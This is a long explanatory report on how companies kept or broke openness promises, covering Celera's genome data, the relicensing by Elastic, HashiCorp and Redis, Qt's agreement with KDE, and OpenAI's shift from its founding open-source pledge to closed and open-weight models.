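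These terms were narrower than what Venter had promised in his testimony only eight months earlier. The United States had no database right like Europe's, so Celera needed a contract to prevent resale. But the contract also required companies to negotiate a licence for commercial use, and Venter had said that scientists could seek intellectual property protection for discoveries made with the data. Celera maintained that it had offered to use GenBank if users agreed not to compete with the company, and that the public project had refused because its international agreements ruled out such conditions.

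The protest came mainly from scientists who worked with large amounts of data. Ewan Birney of the European Bioinformatics Institute co-wrote an open letter against the deal. He thought the deal was tolerable for people studying one gene but bad for those who needed to compare many. Harold Varmus, a former NIH director, asked what the journal would do when an academic wanted to withhold data too. Bruce Alberts, president of the National Academy of Sciences, first supported the agreement as a way to persuade companies to release data, then said its terms for private scientists looked unworkable.

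Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, called the arrangement "an excellent solution for scientists", according to the Progress Educational Trust. He could fairly argue that restricted data was better than none. But the journal had some bargaining power, because Celera wanted scientific recognition and other scientists could not assess its claims without seeing the sequence. *Science* gave up that power by waiving its rule.

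It waived the rule again in 2002 for a rice genome from the agricultural company Syngenta, and Genome Biology (2002) reported complaints that the exception had quickly become a precedent. According to Russo's *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*, Kennedy called the Celera agreement "an aberration" that year but would not rule out another.

### From subscriptions to GenBank

Drug companies paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. They were mostly paying to see the data early. Venter remarked that Amgen, Novartis and Pharmacia had signed up "knowing damn well" that the data would be public in two years. At its peak, the service had about 200 academic and 25 corporate subscribers, and Agres, in *Dueling Databases*, put its total earnings at hundreds of millions of dollars.

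The business faltered because the public project offered much the same information free. Celera ousted Venter in 2002 and turned to developing drugs, according to GRAIN's *Celera to quit selling genome information*. Genome Biology reported in February 2004 that the version of the genome from the *Science* paper was in GenBank. Celera closed the subscription service in 2005 and deposited 30 billion letters of human, rat and mouse DNA. It still kept some data private, including a collection of single-letter variations from 39 people and a chimpanzee, according to *Free genome databases finally defeat Celera*.

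| Celera's promise | What Celera did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998: release data at least every three months | Released most of it for the first time in 2001 | Lapsed |
| June 1998: put the complete human sequence in the public domain after three years | Put an incomplete draft in GenBank in 2004 | Kept late, in part |
| April 2000: publish in a scientific journal and give researchers free access | Did so in February 2001 | Kept |
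| April 2000: place no restrictions on scientists' use | Banned redistribution and unlicensed commercial use | Narrowed |

By 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in Celera's 2001 draft. Celera could no longer easily sell the draft when it finally deposited it and made it freely available.

### Research lost during the delay

The economist Heidi Williams measured how much Celera's restrictions hindered other researchers. Celera sequenced 1,682 of the 27,882 known human genes before the public project did. Its terms covered each of these genes until the public project sequenced it too, which happened in 2002 for 1,047 of them and in 2003 for the other 635. Williams compared the 1,682 genes with 2,851 that the public project first sequenced in 2001.

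| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 linking it to a trait or disease | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Genes with at least a tentative link | 40% | 56% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

Williams calculated that there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests if Celera's genes had matched the others. These figures are probably too high, because the public project had started with genes of known medical importance and Celera's were less promising on average. When Williams allowed for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the gap shrank from 0.88 papers per gene to 0.33. With that adjustment, the shortfall across Celera's genes is about 550 papers and 24 tests. Williams put the overall reduction in research and products at 20 to 30 percent.

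Williams ran two further tests in case Celera's genes were less promising to begin with. She first followed the same genes over time and found that scientists published more about a gene as soon as it entered the public domain. She then compared the genes released in 2002 with those released in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict its release year, so the two groups should have been similar. The 2003 genes soon caught up in number of papers, but several years later scientists still knew of fewer links between those genes and traits. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research for each extra year of restrictions.

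Some scientists may have studied other genes instead, which would make the total loss smaller. Williams did not judge whether Celera did more harm than good. After Celera appeared, the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, and the competition may have led to earlier research on every gene.

The study concerns contract terms rather than patents, although Celera was also applying for gene patents at the time, which may have deterred some researchers. Academics were officially allowed to use the data for non-commercial work, but one scientist told Williams she was unsure whether the ban on redistribution barred her from sharing them with her own graduate students.

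### Why published data stays public

Merck could not practically withdraw a sequence from GenBank, because other people already had copies. The same is true when a developer publishes model weights. The published sequence also kept blocking later patents. Todd Dickinson, a former US patent commissioner, explained in The Scientist's *Staking claims* that public deposits were useful partly because they proved the date of disclosure.

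Publication did not immediately rule out a patent, because American law let discoverers apply up to a year after publishing their own work. Merges thought that a company's announcement that it would not apply gave users at most an estoppel claim, and proposed an official "Patent Waived" notice. The SNP Consortium's registrations gave up the right to a patent. For other published data, the discoverers' chance to apply ended a year after publication.

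The US Supreme Court has since invalidated patents on naturally occurring DNA sequences. ELSIhub's *Patenting and Licensing in Genomics* (2025) notes that some people want Congress to reverse those decisions. Even if Congress did, the sequences Merck paid for would be too old to patent.

Celera's 1998 promise offered no such protection. Scientists had neither a copy of the data nor a licence to it, and a court would have had to decide whether testimony about a company's "plan" was binding. They got the data because the public project also produced it. Morgan recalls Venter telling the NIH in 1998 to leave the human genome alone and sequence the mouse, although Venter urged Congress that June not to cut public funding. The Wellcome Trust instead doubled its support for human sequencing in Britain. If the public project had stopped because of Celera's promise, Celera could have withheld a much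 more valuable database.

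## Open-source licences: Elastic, HashiCorp, Redis and Qt

Scientists could keep using the gene sequences Merck had published even if it never published another, but people who depend on a program also need its next version, with new features and security fixes. An open-source licence normally stays in force for code already released, but it does not oblige the company to release anything more on the same terms. Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis, whose programs run behind many websites and business systems, moved new versions to more restrictive licences between 2021 and 2024, although Elastic and Redis had promised in writing that they never would. The first owner of Qt, a toolkit for building programs with windows and menus, made a firmer arrangement with its users in 1998, and it has lasted through three changes of owner.

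### How a company closes the next version

Copyright in code normally belongs to the person who wrote it or to their employer. A company whose employees wrote a whole program can therefore publish the next version under any licence it likes.

Outside contributors can make this much harder. Suppose 200 volunteers wrote a third of a company's program, which is released under the GPL, the licence Sun used for MySQL. The GPL is a copyleft licence, meaning that any version the company distributes that includes the volunteers' code must carry the same terms. To close the next version, the company would have to get permission from all 200 volunteers or rewrite their third of the code.

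A contributor licence agreement (CLA) removes the obstacle. Before the company accepts any code, the contributor signs a contract that transfers the copyright or lets the company reuse the code on terms it chooses. Oracle could close Solaris because Sun had collected such rights from its contributors.

After Elastic changed its licence, the programmer Drew DeVault urged developers never to sign a contributor licence agreement, in *Elasticsearch does not belong to Elastic* (2021). The advice works for copyleft code, but Elastic's program had the permissive Apache licence, which lets anyone build a closed product from the code. IanKelling, a reader of the Linux news site LWN, pointed out in *Elastic promises "open"—delivers proprietary* (2021) that a company can write its new code under a closed licence and combine it with the old. Redis used the BSD licence, which is equally permissive, so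 having many copyright holders would not have stopped either company.

Foster (2024) notes in *The New Dynamics of Open Source* that the company must also control the project's decisions. Foster quotes the computer scientist Dirk Riehle as saying that companies tend to leave open source once the product has found its market and they need goodwill less urgently. By then their investors expect a return, and other companies may be earning money from the same code.

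Changing the licence on code already released would go much further, and none of the companies here tried it. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) considers licences whose terms the developer could later modify, and acknowledges that some users would avoid such software for fear of having to remove it.

### Elastic and the Apache licence

Elasticsearch is a search engine that companies run on their own data, such as product catalogues and server logs. In 2018 Elastic published the source code of X-Pack, its set of add-ons, under a licence that limited what people could do with it. In Elastic's *Doubling Down on Open* (2018), Shay Banon, who created Elasticsearch, assured users that the existing Apache-licensed code would keep its licence, and added, "We will remain an open source company." On a companion page, later quoted in AWS's *Stepping up for a truly open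 source Elasticsearch*, Elastic wrote that it had not changed the licence of its Apache code, "and we never will".

In January 2021 Elastic announced that, from version 7.11, users of Elasticsearch and its charting tool, Kibana, could choose between the company's own Elastic License and the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which the database company MongoDB had written. Neither is an open-source licence. Under the SSPL, anyone who offers the software as a service must publish the code for the entire service, including the programs that manage, monitor and back it up. *OSS*, by the software analyst firm RedMonk, calls this requirement nearly impossible to comply with in practice. According to AWS, Elastic added a footnote to its old promise saying that "circumstances have changed".

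Elastic revoked its pledge for future versions. Its *Doubling down on open, Part II* described the change as moving its Apache-licensed code to new terms. Elastic could point out that version 7.10 is still under the Apache licence, but the licence already protected old versions, so the pledge mattered only for later ones.

Elastic attributed the change to competition from cloud providers. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sold Elasticsearch as a service, and Elastic complained that such companies profited from its work without contributing back. Elastic's *Amazon* traces the company's grievances to 2015. AWS replied that it had submitted its changes to Elasticsearch, and linked to nine of them. It had also made more than 230 contributions in 2020 to Lucene, the search library on which Elasticsearch is built. Foster's figures support Elastic's complaint for Elasticsearch itself, since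 Elastic employees wrote at least 96% of the code added in the year before the change.

InfoQ (2021) reported that Peter Zaitsev, co-founder of the database company Percona, thought the "never" promise had been important to many contributors. Since so few outsiders contributed regularly, it probably mattered more to companies deciding whether to build on Elasticsearch. Elastic was more careful with its next promise. In 2021 it committed to keeping its free features free, but the announcement ended with a paragraph like Moderna's that listed the licensing of its code among its forward-looking statements.

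AWS responded within about a week by announcing a fork. It later named the fork OpenSearch and based it on version 7.10.2. In September 2024 Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source software.

A few weeks earlier, on 29 August, Elastic had added an open-source licence, the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), to the two existing options. Under this copyleft licence, a company that modifies a program and lets people use it over a network must offer those users the modified source code, but doesn't have to publish everything else it uses to run the service. Banon wrote that the 2021 change had been painful but "it worked", because Amazon was now fully invested in its own fork (Elastic).

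Elastic could again call itself an open-source company, which it had promised to remain. But it did not restore the Apache licence, so a business that wants to build a closed product from current Elasticsearch code still has fewer rights than Elastic promised in 2018.

### HashiCorp and code that opens after four years

HashiCorp's best-known product is Terraform, which sets up servers and networks that engineers describe in text files. The company had made its tools open source for about a decade. Runtime's *As HashiCorp adopts the BSL* quoted HashiCorp's 2021 share prospectus, in which the founders wrote that open source "has always played a critical role in infrastructure software". That sentence describes an industry, so a user could hardly enforce it as a promise about Terraform's licence.

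On 10 August 2023 HashiCorp (2023) announced that future releases of its products, including Terraform and seven others, would move from the open-source Mozilla Public License to the Business Source License (BSL). HashiCorp said it spent tens of millions of dollars a year developing open-source products, while other vendors used the code for their own commercial goals and contributed little. Its technology chief, Armon Dadgar, told Runtime that he did not think "asking them politely" would work, given those vendors' incentives (*HashiCorp closes a door*).

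The BSL is a source-available licence that turns into an open-source one after a delay. MariaDB, the company behind the MySQL fork, introduced it in 2013. *Open Source at a Crossroads* (2025) explains that the delay is four years unless the company chooses a shorter one. HashiCorp filled in the blanks as follows, according to BMann Consulting's *Business Source License*:

- People may use the software in their business straight away, unless they offer it to others in competition with HashiCorp's products.
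- Four years after HashiCorp publishes a release, that release comes under the Mozilla licence, and the ban on competing ends.

The four-year wait applies to each release separately. If HashiCorp published one version in October 2023 and another in October 2024, a competitor could use the first from October 2027 and the second from October 2028. The competitor would always be four years behind and could not use HashiCorp's recent security fixes.

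A delayed-opening licence is much more dependable than a promise to open the code later, because the company grants the future permission when it publishes the release, and users already have the code. HashiCorp doesn't have to do anything when the date arrives, and a new owner could not cancel the permission just by changing its plans. However, the licence covers only published releases, so HashiCorp could still release the next version on different terms. None of its BSL releases can open before August 2027, so the arrangement is still untested.

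HashiCorp's *Business Source License* restricts competitors, and it defines a competing product partly by whether it "significantly overlaps" with what HashiCorp sells. In a manifesto passage quoted by Willison (2023), a group of Terraform users argued that every company now had to wonder whether its work counted as competition. They asked HashiCorp to reverse the change and prepared a fork, initially called OpenTF (Edge, 2023, *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF*). More than 100 companies supported the manifesto. On 25 August, fifteen days after HashiCorp's announcement, the group launched the fork, now called OpenTofu, under the Linux Foundation.

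### Redis and the promise to stay BSD

Redis is a database that keeps data in a computer's memory so websites can fetch it quickly. In August 2018 the company behind it, then called Redis Labs, restricted the sale of some add-on modules. Rumours spread that Redis itself was no longer open source. Redis (2018) answered that the core program's licence had never changed: "It is BSD and will always remain BSD." Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and blogs as antirez, gave the same assurance.

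Edge (2018), in *Redis modules and the Commons Clause*, warned that the promise might not be "ironclad". At least some contributors had signed a contributor licence agreement that might allow the company, or a later buyer, to relicense their code.

Redis changed its licence on 20 March 2024. From version 7.4, users could choose between the SSPL and the company's own licence, which forbids offering Redis as a managed service. Redis (2024) explained that most commercial sales of Redis went through the largest cloud providers, although the company paid for most of the development. Those providers would now need an agreement with the company to offer new versions. Willison (2024) noted that more than 700 people had contributed to the program by then.

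Redis kept versions up to 7.2 under the BSD licence and planned to supply them with critical security fixes until it released version 9.0. This made the change less abrupt for existing users, but once the fixes stopped, each newly discovered flaw would make their right to run the old code less useful. The company had promised that Redis would always be BSD, and it broke that promise for later versions.

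On 28 March, eight days after the announcement, a group that included many of Redis's regular outside contributors launched Valkey, a fork of version 7.2.4. They kept the BSD licence and placed the project under the Linux Foundation.

Redis returned to open source on 1 May 2025 by adding the AGPL as a licence option from version 8. Rowan Trollope, its chief executive, wrote that the 2024 licence change had achieved its goal, since AWS and Google now maintained their own fork, but had "hurt our relationship with the Redis community" (Trollope (2025), in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*). Sanfilippo had rejoined the company in November 2024 and argued for the AGPL. He thought the SSPL had failed because neither the Open Source Initiative nor developers accepted it as open (antirez).

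The choice of licence was odd given the company's earlier views. The company had used the AGPL for its modules until 2018, when it dropped the licence partly because it did not stop cloud providers from selling the software as a service. Seven years later, the company adopted the AGPL for the whole program. The BSD promise remains broken for new versions.

### What happened to contributors and revenue

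Foster counted the people who regularly changed each program's code. The table uses a threshold of ten changes in the period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and five for the others.

| Program | Regular outside contributors, year before the change | After the change | Regular contributors to the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 3 | 2 in a year | OpenSearch: 9 in its first year |
| Terraform | 2 | 2 in a year | OpenTofu: 31 in its first year |
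| Redis | 12 | 0 in six months | Valkey: 29 in six months |

Elastic and HashiCorp lost almost no outside help because they had been getting very little. The two outsiders who contributed regularly to HashiCorp's Terraform had added 84 lines of code in the year before the licence change. At Redis, twelve regular outside contributors, from companies including Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson, had made 54% of the individual changes to the code, while six regular contributors employed by Redis had made 28%. The employees added far more lines, but Foster found that a few very large batches of code inflated that figure.

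The forks also differed in where their developers came from. Eighteen of Valkey's 29 regular developers had worked on Redis, whereas nobody who worked on OpenTofu had contributed to Terraform. Spacelift, a company that sells a service for managing Terraform, wrote more than half of OpenTofu's new code. Amazon's regular developers wrote 80% of the lines added to OpenSearch in its first year and 63% in the year before the project moved to the Linux Foundation.

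By May 2025 Valkey had more than 700 contributors, according to OpenUK's *Redis reverts to open source* (2025). That total probably includes people who had worked only on Redis, because Valkey started as a copy of Redis's code and history. Foster's smaller count is better evidence of who works on the fork. Neither figure measures how many users switched, and Foster suggests studying users next if the data is available.

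The companies changed their licences to earn more, so the obvious test is whether their revenue grew faster afterwards. RedMonk's *Software licensing changes and their impact on financial outcomes* (2024) examined MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, a data company that relicensed part of its platform in 2018. Their revenue kept rising after the changes, but no faster than before. MongoDB's market value grew enormously, Elastic's grew moderately and HashiCorp's fell. Redis is privately owned and publishes no comparable figures.

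These results give companies little reason to expect a jump in sales after changing a licence. The changes may still have helped, because revenue growth might have slowed if cloud providers had continued to sell the new versions. RedMonk had few companies to study, no comparison group, and no data on Confluent from before its change, so it could not separate the effect of a licence change from other factors. RedMonk disclosed that three of the companies were its clients.

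### Whether forks discipline companies

Defenders of open source often argue that companies must keep their promises because users can fork the code. Two of these three companies returned to an open-source licence, and Redis supports the argument better. It lost all its regular outside contributors and reversed course after thirteen months. Trollope admitted that relations had suffered. Sanfilippo's account of the reversal did not mention the Valkey fork, but RedMonk finds it implausible that Valkey played no part in the company's discussions.

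Yet both companies described the forks as a success. Before 2021, Amazon sold Amazon Elasticsearch Service, which Elastic believed customers confused with its own service. The fork gave Amazon a separate program with a separate name, and Elastic welcomed it for that reason as early as June 2021. A chief executive who reverses an unpopular decision has an obvious reason to claim that it worked, but Elastic welcomed the fork more than three years before it reversed its decision. Elastic would have lost the dispute over who could use its newest code if Amazon had continued as before.

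Elastic and Redis also came back to a safer open-source licence, the AGPL, than the ones they had left. RedMonk argues that the AGPL alone was enough to keep AWS away from MongoDB's code. AWS launched DocumentDB, a database compatible with MongoDB, in January 2019, about three months after MongoDB adopted the SSPL. That was too little time to build a database, so AWS must have chosen to write its own code while MongoDB still used the AGPL. If large cloud providers avoid AGPL programs anyway, Elastic and Redis could regain the open-source label at little commercial cost.

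In March 2024 Redis had also begun to require a CLA from every contributor. This hardly mattered under the BSD licence, but under the AGPL a CLA gives the company rights that nobody else has. Redis can put an outsider's work into a closed product, while the outsider must follow the AGPL when reusing the company's code. The agreements also allow Redis to close its next version, so its return to open source is little evidence of what it will do under future commercial pressure.

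HashiCorp faced a well-supported fork, OpenTofu, but by May 2025 it had not returned to an open-source licence as Elastic and Redis had. It had lost no important contributors, and the companies behind OpenTofu were largely the competitors it wanted to exclude. Redis lost the most development work and returned the quickest, as one would expect if forks work as a punishment. But three cases are too few to establish this, and Redis may have moved quickly because Elastic had already returned.

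A fork also needs people with the money and skill to maintain it. Among about eighteen projects that companies had relicensed since 2018, Foster found lasting forks only after the changes by Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis. Amazon and Google had strong reasons to pay for Valkey because they sold services based on it. If no wealthy company depends on a program, its users have the same legal right to fork it but may have nobody to do the work.

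Companies may also lose contributors before they break any promise. In *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024), contributors to AI software said that others have a policy of avoiding projects controlled by one company. They considered start-ups riskier than large firms because start-ups are under more pressure to earn money. One contributor gave the example of Hugging Face, an AI company that moved a program for running language models from the Apache licence to a restrictive one.

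A company can reassure such people by donating its project to a neutral foundation, which usually takes the trademark and gives outsiders a share in decisions. In April 2025 the software company Synadia allegedly tried to take back NATS, a messaging system it had donated to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. The foundation kept both the project and its name. RedMonk described such donations as irreversible, and argued that a foundation's promise of neutrality would be worthless if companies could withdraw their projects whenever it suited them.

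### Qt's agreement with its users

Trolltech, a Norwegian company, kept ownership of Qt rather than donating it, but gave users a remedy if free releases stopped. Volunteers were using Qt to build KDE, a free desktop for Linux, and worried that Trolltech or a future buyer might end Qt's free releases. *The KDE/Qt License History* recounts that leading KDE developers met the company's owners and set up a foundation with them. In an agreement signed on 22 June 1998, Trolltech promised to release a new free version at least every twelve months. If it failed, the last free version would be released under the BSD licence.

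This penalty worked because Trolltech earned money by selling commercial licences to companies that did not want to meet the conditions of the free edition. If the same code were available under the BSD licence, those companies could build closed programs with Qt without paying.

The same penalty would not have affected Elastic or Redis, because their old code was already under permissive licences and users had every right the KDE Free Qt Foundation could have given them. To deter those companies, an agreement would have had to give users something they lacked, such as rights to future versions.

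The current terms date from KDE Free Qt Foundation's *Software License Agreement* (2015). The Qt Company, which then owned the toolkit, granted the foundation a perpetual and irrevocable licence to publish Qt under BSD terms, and other open-source licences if it wished. Every new free release automatically falls under this grant. So do outside contributions and any work the company has published but not yet released. The foundation may use its rights only if at least one of the following happens:

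- twelve months pass without an important new release of the free edition;
- twelve months pass after the company releases a version of Qt without a matching free one;
- twelve months pass after the company publishes unreleased work without making the source code available under the agreed free licences;
- the foundation's board unanimously decides to use them.

The foundation must then give at least three months' notice, and the problem must still exist when the notice expires.

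The Qt Company also uses contributor agreements, but its agreements help keep the software open. The 2015 contract requires the company to collect rights broad enough to pass on to the foundation, whereas a company that collected them only for itself could close the code. The Qt Company also needs the board's approval to use a new version of the agreement.

Two representatives of KDE and two of the company sit on the board. According to KDE, its representatives decide tied votes. They can therefore act against the company's wishes once one of the twelve-month limits has passed. Without such a breach, the decision must be unanimous.

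In a mailing-list discussion relayed in *Changes to Qt offering* (Terrier, 2020), Intel engineer Thiago Macieira pointed out that the foundation could give the code to a single organisation to restart the commercial business, rather than publish it for everyone. That would preserve the income that paid for Qt's development.

### How the agreement survived three sales

By 2004 the agreement expressly covered a merger, buyout or liquidation of Trolltech (KDE, 2004). Nokia bought the company and signed a new version in July 2009. Digia, a Finnish software company, bought Qt from Nokia in 2012. It accepted the existing terms by letter that September and signed its own agreement in April 2013. Digia then transferred the business to The Qt Company, which accepted the terms in March 2015 and negotiated the current version that December. The company is now called Qt Group, and the agreement remains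 in force.

National Semiconductor had also told its buyer about its promise, but the manufacturers who needed a $1,000 licence did not have one when the patents were sold. The KDE Free Qt Foundation already had its licence to Qt. It existed only to hold that licence, and could negotiate with each new owner instead of waiting for a regulator to act.

The foundation has won concessions in those negotiations. Schmidt-Wischhöfer, who represents KDE on the board, reported in *Qt is Guaranteed to Stay Free and Open* (2016) that the 2015 agreement added Windows, macOS and iOS to the systems it covered. The company also agreed to release its commercial-only features as free software. In return, the company could license new add-ons under the GPL alone, which let it charge developers who wanted to use them in closed-source programs.

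The owners also had a business reason to cooperate. Lars Knoll of The Qt Company explained that paying customers funded most of the development, while the free edition brought in users, feedback and contributions (Knoll, 2016, in *New agreement with the KDE Free Qt Foundation*). Qt's record therefore partly reflects a business model that benefits from openness. The agreement would matter most if an owner decided that the free edition cost more than it brought in.

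### The 2020 dispute over delayed releases

The company came closest to that position in 2020. In January it announced that it would offer long-term support releases, which receive bug fixes for several years, only to paying customers. According to ifrOSS's *QT, KDE and Corona (maybe)*, this set back two years of talks about updating the agreement. In April, Schmidt-Wischhöfer reported that the company, concerned about revenue during the pandemic, was considering withholding all new releases from non-paying users for twelve months. The company replied that this did not reflect its plans.

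Even if the plan had gone ahead, the foundation might have been unable to respond. The agreement allows up to twelve months between a paid release and the matching free one. If the company released a paid version on 1 March 2027 and no free version followed, the foundation could give notice on 1 March 2028 and use its licence three months later, on 1 June. But if the company published the free version on 31 May, almost fifteen months after the paid one, the foundation could no longer act. Meanwhile, KDE's developers would have been working with old code, and businesses that needed recent fixes would have had a good reason to pay.

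The foundation's rights also cover only code that someone has contributed or the company has published. If Qt Group developed a new version in private and never released it, the foundation could publish the last free version under the BSD licence but could not obtain the new one. Users would then depend on a fork. Its terms would be better than those OpenTofu's developers had, because businesses could use the BSD code in closed products and might help pay for it.

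KDE also has reason to hesitate before using its strongest remedy, a BSD release of Qt. This would cut the sales that fund most of Qt's development, and volunteers might not be able to replace the company's engineers. KDE's history of the agreement records no use of the foundation's licence. The threat has been most useful in negotiations, where KDE could offer changes that helped the company earn money in exchange for keeping more of Qt free.

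## OpenAI's founding promise and its patent pledge

Supporters of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had no signed agreement like the one KDE's developers had about Qt, and no foundation that could enforce one. OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in December 2015 and wrote into its certificate of incorporation that it would try to open-source its technology. OpenAI removed those words in April 2020 and has since kept its most capable models closed while publishing the weights of some weaker ones. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued over the company's change of course and lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue. No court has decided whether the founding promise bound OpenAI.

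### The wording in 2015

On 11 December 2015 OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company with no need to earn a financial return. Its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" papers, blog posts or code, and "our patents (if any) will be shared with ...". OpenAI plainly promised to share its patents, but it promised only to encourage publication. A researcher who published a paper and kept the code private would have satisfied that statement.

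The founders had filed the certificate of incorporation in Delaware three days earlier. The certificate matters more legally because a charity's directors must pursue the purposes in its founding document. OpenAI included a copy in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to California's charity regulator. The certificate commits the corporation to benefiting the public and states that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

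That sentence has three qualifiers. "Seek to" requires an effort, not a result. "For the public benefit" lets the directors withhold technology that they believe would do more harm than good. "When applicable" is not defined in the certificate and could mean almost anything. The wording would clearly allow the directors to keep a model closed because criminals might use it. Keeping it closed because a competitor might copy it would be harder to justify, although they could still argue that the income paid for research that benefits the public.

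Another, much firmer article of the certificate irrevocably dedicates OpenAI's property to the purposes in the article that contains the open-source sentence, and bars any private person from benefiting from the corporation's income or assets. OpenAI therefore committed unconditionally to a set of purposes, one of which was very loosely worded.

### What the founders told each other

The founders had always expected to withhold some work. *OpenAI Email Archives* collects messages made public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's response to it. In June 2015 Sam Altman, who later became chief executive, proposed to Musk that they keep discussing which work to open-source. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release technology that might endanger humanity.

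On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk forwarded a message that criticised its enthusiasm for open-sourcing AI and linked to an essay about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves too quickly for anyone to respond. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied that if safe AI proved harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

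Sutskever gave a second reason in the same email, writing that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk had written before the launch that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. OpenAI was competing with laboratories that paid far more. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, noted that one founding researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, while members of OpenAI's founding team received $275,000 and some start-up stock.

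In Contreras's terms this was partly an inducement pledge, but aimed at employees instead of customers or manufacturers. A researcher who turned down a larger salary because OpenAI promised openness would have relied on the promise more clearly than Pfizer did on Moderna's. But OpenAI had promised only to encourage such researchers to publish, and most of them could leave for another job.

Brockman disclosed part of the private view in March 2016, when a fact checker at *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. In his draft answer, he wrote that this was the best approach in the short term but might not be later, for example if a technology was dangerous. Musk approved the answer.

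### Removing the promise from the documents

OpenAI repeated its wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" in its early tax returns, where American charities must describe their mission. Willison (2026) compared the filings year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that OpenAI dropped this passage from the 2018 return. The edit affected more than publicity, because the tax authorities can use the description to judge whether a charity is still pursuing its mission.

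In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter setting out its principles. OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected to share more research on safety, policy and standards. OpenAI thus warned the public to expect less openness, but only for reasons of safety and security, and did not mention competitors or revenue as reasons to publish less.

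Two years later OpenAI amended its certificate of incorporation. Under the new wording, the company "will seek to distribute" its technology for the public benefit when applicable, according to a court filing that sets out both versions (OpenAI, 2025). The change from "open source" to "distribute" is large, because a company that sells access to a model over the internet is distributing its technology in the ordinary sense of the word, even if nobody outside the company can inspect or copy the model.

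### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI first acted on its caution with the language model GPT-2. In February 2019 it published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. It was concerned that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. Some researchers objected that the danger was exaggerated and that withholding the model prevented others from checking the results.

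OpenAI then released the model in stages. It published a version with about 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on 5 November 2019. It looked for misuse at each stage before releasing a larger version. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse, although people in a survey rated the full model's text as slightly more credible than the previous version's.

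OpenAI's decision to publish GPT-2 nine months after withholding it is the best evidence that its safety concerns were sincere. It had no product based on GPT-2 to protect, and a company that was hiding the model for commercial reasons would have had little cause to release it. The delay may have achieved little, however, because two researchers at Brown University had already built and published a model of the same size in August, for an estimated $50,000 in computing time.

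### Why GPT-3 and GPT-4 stayed closed

By then OpenAI needed much more money than its donors were giving. It had announced in 2015 that donors had committed $1 billion, but it received only about $133 million in donations between 2016 and 2020. According to OpenAI (2024), its leaders realised in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power. They created a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

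OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020, a month after amending its certificate, but never released the weights. It began selling access in June, explaining that the income would pay for research, that the model was too large and expensive for most people to run themselves, and that it could cut off customers who misused a service but could not recall a published model. In September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Microsoft could use the underlying model in its own products, while the public had to pay for answers from it.

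When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also withheld most of the research. The technical report gave test results but left out the model's size, design, training data and computing requirements. OpenAI attributed this to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, but that he expected safety to become more important. He also called the company's earlier policy of open-sourcing its work a mistake.

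Sutskever's 2016 email explains only part of why OpenAI came to share less. It supports OpenAI's claim that the founders, including Musk, foresaw a time when the company would share less for the sake of safety. But Sutskever did not suggest in it that OpenAI might keep research secret to stay ahead of rivals, the reason he stressed in 2023. The two motives are hard to separate for GPT-3 and GPT-4 because both were reasons to keep the models closed, though Sutskever had no obvious reason to overstate the commercial one.

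OpenAI did keep publishing models that mattered less to its business. In September 2022, for example, it released Whisper, its speech-to-text model, under a permissive open-source licence.

### The return to open weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model with open weights, which developers quickly adopted. At the end of that month Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source, but that not everyone at the company agreed and the issue was not its highest priority. On 31 March he promised an open-weight language model "in the coming months".

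The model missed its early-summer target because Altman postponed it in June and again in July, the second time for more safety tests. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache licence, in two sizes with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. These were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but it did not publish their training data. Altman's March promise counts as kept, though late if it included the summer target.

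Before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained a copy of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer attacks, as a hostile user might. They concluded that even this copy stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. The test is good evidence that safety affected the decision. The decision was also easier because the model was not OpenAI's best. It performed about as well on reasoning tests as o4-mini, a small model that OpenAI had been selling since April. Two days after the release, the company launched GPT-5, its new flagship, without publishing the weights.

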